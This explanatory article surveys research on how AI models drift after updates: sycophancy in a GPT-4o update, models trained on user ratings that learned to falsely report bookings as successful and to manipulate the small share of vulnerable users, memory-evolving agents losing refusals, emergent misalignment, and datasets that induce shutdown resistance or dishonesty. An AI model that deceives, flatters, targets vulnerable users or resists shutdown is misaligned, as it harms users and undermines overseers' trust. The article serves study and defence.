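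The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This gives some support to Cursor's argument, since reactions from real users helped expose the problem, but only after the update had reached everyone.

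OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned early trials for volunteers in some cases and promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

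Five months before the GPT-4o update, an experiment showed that the same kind of reward can produce worse behaviour than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered therapy-style talks, booking a trip, advice on risky choices and political questions.

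Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking software failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because admitting an error tended to bring a bad rating. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving only a small share of users this weakness. Even when just 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The result held when the descriptions no longer said outright that these users were gullible. The model wasn't designed to look for vulnerable people, but it learned to treat the two groups differently because that earned the highest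 reward from both.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. That behaviour is harder to detect because each message can look like reasonable advice.

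Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. An A/B test would have a similar problem, because a change that affects 2 per cent of users can't move the share of satisfied users by more than 2 percentage points, and here the ratings would have gone up.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated and some of the situations were artificial, particularly the advice on risky choices. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to respond in this way. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues with human participants, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. The models in the main experiment were small even for 2024, but a 27-billion-parameter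 model from another family, Gemma-2, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

Later events support part of this. The GPT-4o update showed that training on real users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy that standard tests don't detect, and Composer's broken tool calls showed a deployed model avoiding negative rewards by exploiting gaps in what the training process recorded. Neither company reported a model that singled out susceptible users, though the usual averages would be a poor way to find such a model. Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer would have to inspect the model's outputs on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Outside evaluators normally have no access to those conversations, so they can't run that check.

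## How does an agent change when only its memory is updated?

An AI agent with fixed weights can still change a great deal through its memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's output as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M(x) is what the system retrieves from memory for that task, π_θ is the language model with fixed weights θ, and y is the output. After each task the system can store something new, so M(x) may differ the next time the same x comes up. It can store records of past cases, short lessons drawn from them, small programs that the agent wrote as tools, or new instructions for itself. The system usually retrieves entries by their similarity to the task, and the model typically receives only the few closest ones.

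### One note about one supplier

Suppose an invoice agent handles three bills from a paper supplier. Each is under $500, matches a purchase order and names the usual bank account. The agent approves all three, nobody objects, and it stores the lesson "this supplier is always approved". A month later, a fraudster sends a bill for $18,000 in the supplier's name with a new bank account. The agent retrieves the note by the supplier's name and approves the payment. It then logs a fourth approval, which seems to confirm the note because no one inspected the bill.

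The note left out everything that made the first three bills safe, such as the small amounts and the familiar account. Three bills are also weak evidence, because even if 30 per cent of a supplier's bills were bad, three in a row would be clean about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Training on three examples among thousands would usually change a model's weights only slightly, but a sentence stored in memory can take full effect on the next bill.

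In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a simulated customer-service agent. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. A trend line through the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse.

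### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more careful way to build a memory. Its method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each with an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often the entry has helped or done harm.

A language model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and points out which playbook entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns those lessons into a few small edits instead of rewriting the whole playbook. Ordinary code then merges the edits into the playbook, and a further step removes near-duplicates.

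The small edits are meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in an older method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites its entire memory at each step. At step 60 the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no memory.

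Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE with and without incremental edits on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in everyday apps such as email. The average score was 53.3 without ACE, 56.9 with ACE but no incremental edits, and 70.3 with both. Across their main experiments, ACE beat competing methods by an average of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on financial ones.

ACE can often learn without correct answers, because an agent can see whether its code ran or crashed. Without a clear signal like this, ACE can make the agent perform worse. On one financial labelling task, an agent's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it updated its playbook as it worked, without correct answers. The invoice agent would have a similar problem, since most of its approvals are never confirmed as right or wrong.

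When correct answers were available on the same task, ACE was fairly robust to bad lessons. Accuracy still reached 76.1 per cent when Zhang and colleagues deliberately inserted harmful lessons at every fifth step. It fell below the starting level, to 66.7 per cent, only when they inserted them at every step.

### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement has unintended harmful results. They looked for it in changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow. Models that updated their weights by training on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

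In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate on a standard set of requests for harmful code was 99.4 per cent without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

For a second memory test, the researchers wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Given these histories, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, according to an AI judge and a human judge, but they never did so without them. In one case, a medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the test shows how strongly a bad memory can mislead an agent but not how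 often agents acquire one.

The tool tests gave agents two similar tasks in a row, the second more sensitive than the first. On average, 65.5 per cent of runs were unsafe because the agent either wrote a flawed tool or used a sound one carelessly. Even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of the malicious code hidden in public software. These tests had no before-and-after comparison, so they don't show whether the agents had become less safe.

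An optimiser rearranged the steps in a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its test scores. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final workflow only generated three answers and combined them. Although this looked harmless, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which may also be the most dangerous when the request is harmful.

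When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

### Longer tests in 2026

Studies from 2026 mostly find the same direction of change, but its size varies widely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, and attack success rates rose for every model on all three safety tests. On one test of web-browsing agents, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another test, it rose by less than two percentage points for some models. When agents kept learning during use, most of the increase came early, and no model returned to its starting level. Memories of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless tasks.

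An agent's unsafe behaviour can increase over time for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different lengths and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy. They counted only the unsafe answers that an agent without memory avoided and that they could trace to a stored entry.

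In two simulated offices, violation rates rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for agents whose memory searched broadly through old material, but stayed mostly between 10 and 20 per cent for agents whose memory was limited to recent items. The upward trend largely remained when the order of past interactions was shuffled, so the main cause was the accumulated content rather than its order. The rates are inflated because the researchers chose requests that had caused violations with at least one memory design in a pilot, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at a lower level. Agents that work on a user's own computer also exposed passwords and other credentials more often as harmless developer notes accumulated, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested.

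Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured reliability instead of safety, over 50 to 200 sessions with ten memory systems. They distinguish four kinds of ageing:

- Compression loses details when the system summarises.
- Interference buries a fact under similar ones.
- Revision failures leave an outdated value in use.
- Maintenance failures follow events such as a change of model.

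No system did best on all four. With GPT-4o mini, a system that summarised its history had lost 88 per cent of the tested facts by session 50. A system that stored the raw history lost none, but gave an outdated answer for 57 per cent of the facts that had changed. The replies usually remained fluent, so a user would have seen little sign of these errors. Swapping the model that maintained the memory made one system lose an extra 64 per cent of its stored facts, while systems that kept raw records lost almost nothing. A company can therefore damage an agent's memory by upgrading the language model that maintains it.

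Decline is common but not inevitable. *TAME* (2026) reports that during harmless use, an agent's ability may improve while its trustworthiness declines in some domains and fluctuates in others. In *AMemGym* (2026), agents that received feedback on their memory management consistently outperformed a version that never changed. All these studies used simulated work, and none followed a real company's agent for months.

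### Memory compared with weights

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists four advantages of storing what an agent learns as text: people can read it, it is easy to change, it can move between systems, and it leaves earlier skills in the weights untouched. The invoice team can find the note about the paper supplier, check its date and delete it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this could help companies meet legal duties to erase personal data. But agents can still lose information stored in memory, as context collapse and the summarising systems show.

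Deleting an entry may not remove its influence. If the supplier note leads to ten more approvals before someone deletes it, those approvals are still in the log, and the agent can infer the same rule from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from suspect lessons were more often suspect, though this is only a correlation.

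Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the records of past cases, write fresh lessons for each task when needed, and discard them afterwards. On simulated household tasks, an agent using Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded its lessons and 26.7 per cent when it kept them. With a stronger model, the difference was much smaller, at 96.0 against 92.7 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with those for ACE, which gains by keeping lessons, but Wang and colleagues didn't test ACE. Quality control may explain part of the difference. In one of their side experiments, a stronger model screened each lesson before storage, and success rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent.

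An agent can cause harm by combining memory entries that are each sound. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an agent that processed two authorised emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It stored a summary that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

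The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of notes. With 200 notes and five retrieved per invoice, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets. The team could read all the notes in an afternoon but test only a tiny sample of the sets. A release gate for memory therefore has to run the agent on test invoices with its memory attached, rather than only approve each note separately.

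### Does readable memory make an agent predictable?

A stored entry sometimes predicts what an agent will do. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) identifies an "experience-following property", a tendency to repeat what the agent did in similar stored cases. Slanted memories also had a consistent effect in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), where they worsened 38 to 83 per cent of the tested tool settings, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories.

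Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved entries before the agent answers. It caught 97 per cent of violations in one simulated office and 98 per cent in the other, but judging from its overall scores, roughly half its warnings were false alarms. Because it needs the actual request, it can't predict how the agent will behave next month.

The strongest evidence against relying on the readability of an agent's memory comes from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how altering agents' memories affected their performance. Emptying or replacing the raw records of past cases usually reduced performance sharply. Corrupting the condensed lessons, swapping them for irrelevant ones or filling the space with meaningless symbols often had little effect. Larger models showed the same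 pattern. Short lessons are the easiest entries for an auditor to read, but the agent may be ignoring what they say.

The content of lessons does matter in some settings. When Wang and colleagues tested an agent on the same 30 tasks, it succeeded on 40 per cent with correct skills, 20 per cent with incorrect ones and 23 per cent with none. Still, the symbol test raises a doubt about the safety results of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. They attribute the damage to the content of the memories, because equally long prompts without memories did little harm. But those prompts also lacked the framing that presents a text as past experience, which could be part of the cause.

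*DriftGuard* (2026) makes the related point that the content of a retrieved memory doesn't reveal whether it caused an agent's error. The invoice team can find out by running the same invoice several times with and without the supplier note and comparing the decisions. Deleting a note is much easier than removing one example's influence from a model's weights, and this is probably a bigger practical advantage of memory than readability.

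*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete log of changes may not reveal drift if the criterion for selecting updates has changed too. Suppose the invoice agent once stored only approvals that an inspector had confirmed, and now stores any approval that drew no complaint. The new notes look just like the old ones, but the evidence behind them is weaker.

Reading an agent's notes also reveals only its current memory. When Shao and colleagues tested their customer-service agent at round 50, it had not yet granted the refund that would change its behaviour, so the refund could not have appeared in its notes.

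## Can the effect of new training data be forecast before the update?

A team that updates a model's weights has all the training data before the model changes, which is one advantage over letting a memory grow. In principle, the team could forecast the data's effects and leave out whatever would cause harm. But even someone who reads the data carefully may find nothing wrong, because training can change behaviour that appears nowhere in the data.

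### Narrow data with broad effects

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, although the requests in the examples never asked for it. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Twenty per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, compared with 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

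*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The insecure code was nearly the same with or without the teaching request, so a reviewer who inspected only the code could not have told which dataset would cause the harmful change.

The effect also depends on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07 to 0.68 per cent. The Qwen 2.5 models in the original study were relatively unaffected, but training on bad medical advice later made one of them misaligned. A forecast therefore has to consider both the data and the model.

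Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. One account is that a model already represents what kind of author is writing and uses this representation on every topic. Training on insecure code would then shift it towards a malicious author and change answers on every topic. Another account is that the code examples change some weights that also happen to affect unrelated answers, as the formula for one-step side effects would suggest. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the insecure code erodes earlier safety training.

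Nadaf tested the first two accounts on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a few internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout a narrow fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that the broad change depends on something already in the model. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf tested only one model.

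### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

A reader can at least see that the code in emergent misalignment is bad, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data seem unrelated to the trait they pass on.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their design. A language model, the teacher, receives the instruction "You love cats" and then continues lists of numbers. A filter removes visible references to cats. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these samples and ask it 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is. Subliminal learning has occurred if the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although it never saw the instruction.

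The effect can be large. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened for any link to Ronald Reagan. After fine-tuning, the model named Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4 per cent of the time, up from 9.4 per cent.

Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises an explanation that fits this finding, in which the teacher's instruction has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The student acquires a similar vector as it learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and that vector should have much the same meaning in a copy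 of the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Suppose the invoice company trains a small model on explanations written by a larger one from the same family. The small model could pick up a quirk of the larger one even if every explanation is correct and shows no sign of it.

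### How well experts predict side effects

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people can foresee such effects. Their automated search produced 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers with no link to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

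Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets cause several behaviours. A frontier language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86 per cent.

Part of that lead comes from one answer that was often correct. About 67 per cent of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often, so a person who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the behaviour that each dataset was built to cause counts as correct, the researchers score 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 57 per cent, while random guessing would score 12.5 per cent.

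The search favoured datasets that mislead readers, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary data. The datasets were also small, at about 150 examples each, and some didn't produce the same effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. But the problem does occur in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and found only after deployment that the data had made the model more dishonest.

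### Estimating the influence of each example

Data attribution replaces reading with calculation. It estimates how a particular output would change if the team removed some training examples or added others. Give each training example i an importance uᵢ, where 1 means that it counts normally and 0 means that the team leaves it out. If f(u) is the output of the model trained with those settings, then

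f(u) ≈ f(all included) + Σ Iᵢ (uᵢ − 1)

Here Iᵢ, the influence of example i, is the rate at which the output changes as the example's importance increases. Suppose the invoice model gives an invoice a score of 0.80, and three old verdicts have influences of 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01 on that score. Removing all three should lower the score by 0.04, to 0.76.

The influences are hard to calculate because an example seen early in training changes the weights, which changes the effect of every later example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) solves this by working backwards through the whole training run, step by step, to find how a small change in each example's importance would have affected the final output. It also fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only the data can change the result.

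To test the method, they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual change with the prediction. They repeated this with different removals and calculated the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 1 if the predictions put the outcomes in exactly the right order and 0 if they do no better than chance. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions got worse as the share of removed data rose to 20 per cent, because the formula is a straight-line approximation.

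In practice, analysing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so the scores of 100 invoices would need the equivalent of 300 to 500 training runs. After that, though, the team can estimate the effect of removing any combination of examples without further training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the influences on many outputs at once.

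A later test found that the method can fail over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward calculation grew so large that 44.7 per cent of the scores were unusable. Capping that growth made the scores usable, but their correlation with actual retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. In four windows of 100 steps on a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

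The invoice team's monthly update would fit into such a window, since one pass over 400 verdicts in batches of 32 takes 13 steps. But the rankings of individual training examples didn't carry over to runs with a different random seed, where the correlation was at most 0.09. If the team removes the most harmful verdicts and retrains with a new random order, other verdicts may be the harmful ones.

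Patterns across whole types of data did carry over. In every run, worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts were over-represented among the blocks of text with the strongest effects, both helpful and harmful. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, which probably explains some of this gap.

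Both studies tested only the removal of data that the model had already trained on. A team planning an update needs to know what new data will add, and the high correlations don't show that attribution can predict this. Attribution is better suited to explaining a trial update that has gone wrong, for example by finding which verdicts raised the scores of small foreign suppliers.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

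A narrower forecast asks which old cases a model will start to get wrong. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, train a separate forecasting model for this purpose. They update a language model on one new example, check which answers to old examples have changed, and repeat this for many new examples. The forecasting model learns to represent each example as a list of numbers, h, such that

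probability of forgetting j after learning i = σ(h(j) · h(i) + bⱼ)

The dot product h(j) · h(i) is large when learning example i tends to make the model forget example j. The term bⱼ captures how easily the model forgets j regardless of what it learns, and σ converts the sum into the probability of forgetting j. If bⱼ is −2, that probability is 27 per cent when the dot product is 1 and 73 per cent when it is 3. The dot product resembles the gradient overlap in the side-effect formula, but the forecasting model learns it from past updates instead of computing it from gradients.

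*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) records how much past updates raised the loss on old examples in a table, with a row for each new task and a column for each old example. It then forecasts a new update's effect by filling in the missing cells in its row. Suppose an earlier update raised the loss on three old invoices by 2, 4 and 6 units. If a new update raises the loss on the first by 1 unit, and the rows are proportional, the team can expect rises of 2 and 3 units on the others. Real tables combine several such patterns. The team can then replay the old examples with the largest predicted rises.

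Forecasting avoids the need to run the updated model on all the old data, which matters for a large language model with a huge training archive. The invoice team, however, can train a candidate model and score every old invoice with it, which measures the actual effect for little money.

### Looking for traits inside the model

Some methods use the model itself to interpret the data. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that distinguish responses showing a trait, such as flattery, from responses that don't. Ye and colleagues count persona vectors among the interpretability methods that researchers have adapted to screen training data.

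Suppose each response produced only two numbers, which average 3 and 1 for flattering answers and 1 and 1 for honest ones. The averages differ by 2 on the first number and 0 on the second, so flattery shows up only in the first. If the answers in a new training set average 2.5 on that number and the model's own answers to the same questions average 1.2, training on the new answers will probably make the model more flattering. A reviewer might miss this if each new answer is only slightly warmer than usual.

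Directions like these can also track a model during training. Kaplan describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that was built on four kinds of fine-tuning data and separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly on three new kinds. But it detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so it can detect harmful changes but gives little advance warning of them.

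For each of 75 groups of questions, Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one. These forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over as many as 375 steps, mostly because some questions are easy to shift with any training. The forecasts didn't show which dataset was more dangerous. After training, the models given insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those given the supposedly harmless teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

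### From Data to Behavior

Wang and colleagues simulate the effect of training without changing any weights. They run the untrained model on the new data and average its activations at the last token of each example. This average, h, is a rough summary of the dataset. They then ask the same model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the summary to its activations as it answers:

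new activation = original activation + α × h

The factor α sets the strength of the simulated training. The forecast is the rate at which the altered model gives a particular answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets designed to pass on a preference without mentioning it.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
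| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method forecast a 23.2 per cent preference for pandas, but the actual figure was 63.4 per cent. The method still gave a warning, while a keyword search and a language model that read the data found nothing.

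These results probably overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the forecast. A team that doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose α this way, and the forecast can change sharply with α. With a summary based on only four of the Reagan examples, it was 17.6 per cent at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, because too strong an addition makes the model produce nonsense. The datasets also consisted entirely of biased examples, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures with normal data to be harder.

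The method's main advantage is that it takes less computing time than fine-tuning. On Qwen3-14B, the forecasts took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-12b-it, they took about a tenth of the fine-tuning time. The method needs access to the model's activations, so customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can't use it.

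### Alignment Forecasting

The most thorough test so far is *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will meaningfully increase a particular failure, such as sycophancy, deception or resistance to oversight. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, though they didn't train every model on every dataset.

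Ten of the datasets contain a narrow flaw in one field. In one, the assistant enthusiastically approves bad business ideas, and in another it makes confident financial predictions without mentioning uncertainty. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that an AI safety monitor didn't flag. Six datasets contain ordinary, checked questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 are samples of real training data, and in most of them flawed examples make up 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

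Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after fine-tuning, with 20 answers sampled for each question. One option per question shows the failure. In a question on sycophancy, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the sycophantic option agrees wholeheartedly.

A failure counts as "emerged" only if the increase passes two tests. The first is a statistical test across the 200 questions, which checks that the rise is unlikely to be chance. The second requires the rise to exceed what harmless fine-tuning does to the same model:

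minimum rise = average rise after harmless training + K × its standard deviation

Chen and colleagues chose K for each model so that no more than 5 per cent of harmless runs would pass by mistake. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 2. Sycophancy then counts as emerged if its rate rises by more than 2 points and the rise also passes the first test.

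The forecasting system combines four signals, all available before the model trains on the new data:

- The base rate is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- Coherence measures how consistently the dataset encourages this particular failure. An AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another language model turns the report into a score.
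- Broad spillover is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes. It reflects the finding that a narrow flaw can spread.
- Susceptibility is how often the model already chooses the bad option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability. Each signal is expressed in standard deviations above or below its average in the training data, and the log-odds of emergence are

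−1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × spillover − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × susceptibility

If all four signals are average, the log-odds are −1.97, a probability of 12 per cent. If spillover and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to 48 per cent. Coherence and spillover are almost the same number in most cases, so the minus sign on coherence is a correction to the spillover term and doesn't mean that a consistent push towards a failure is safe. Leaving coherence out doesn't make the forecasts worse.

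Chen and colleagues fitted the system on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, including GPT-4.1, with datasets not used in the fitting. This imitates the situation of a developer who has experience with old models and wants to forecast how a new one will respond. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 combinations tested, or about 22 per cent.

The system's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.801. This means that, given a random pair of combinations, one in which the failure emerged and one in which it didn't, the system had an 80.1% chance of giving the first a higher score. Random guessing would get an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. The 426 combinations form 31,445 such pairs, and the system ranked about 25,200 of them correctly.

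Frontier language models given a task description and 100 examples from the dataset scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance, at 0.448. An open model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the forecasting task reached 0.682. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals, it reached 0.785, nearly as high as the full system, but its probabilities were much less accurate. The signals therefore account for most of the improvement in ranking, and the regression makes the probabilities usable.

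The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol's 86 per cent in the study by Ye and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In that study, every dataset was known to cause at least one of eight behaviours, and on average half the options were correct. Here the model had to predict whether an effect would occur and exceed a threshold, which is closer to the decision a team faces.

### Screening 100 datasets

A team can't tell from AUROC how many mistakes to expect, because AUROC doesn't specify a cutoff for approving or rejecting a dataset. Chen and colleagues also report performance at a cutoff, with a balanced accuracy of 69.7 per cent. This is the average of the share of emerging failures that the system flags and the share of harmless cases that it clears.

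Suppose a team screens 100 datasets for one failure mode on one model, and training on 22 of them would cause the failure. The true positive and true negative rates can't be worked out from the balanced accuracy alone, so this example assumes that both are 69.7 per cent.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure would emerge | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Failure would not emerge | 24 | 54 | 78 |
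| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The team would flag 39 datasets, of which only 15 would cause the failure. Seven of the 61 it cleared would also cause it, so screening reduces the risk that an approved dataset causes the failure from 22 to about 11 per cent. A team that approved everything would be right more often, 78 times instead of 70, but it would approve all 22 harmful datasets.

The result depends on this assumption. A system with the same balanced accuracy could catch only half the emerging failures but clear 89.4 per cent of harmless cases. The team would then flag 19 datasets, 11 of them correctly, and miss the other 11 harmful ones. Teams can choose to miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the predicted probability of failure at which they reject a dataset.

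Screening for all 16 failure modes at once would produce many more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 30.3 per cent per check, a harmless dataset would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all 16 if the errors were independent. The errors are related, because all 16 forecasts use the same spillover score, but the team would still need a stricter threshold.

A flag is therefore a reason to examine a dataset or train a trial model on it, but it is rarely enough to reject the dataset. The forecasts also distinguish between datasets better than they distinguish between models. Without the two signals that come from reading the data, the AUROC falls to 0.736. Those two signals don't help distinguish between models trained on the same dataset. Only the susceptibility signal does, and it is weak.

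### From test questions to real conversations

The benchmark measures multiple-choice answers, and a model may behave differently when it writes freely. Chen and colleagues tested this by using their forecasts to clean a sample of 1,000 real training conversations, removing 244 of them. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the cleaned data became less misaligned than models trained on the full sample, though the improvement was tiny for three of the four models. Removing 244 conversations at random worked worse on two of the three models where a comparison was possible, but better on GPT-4.1.

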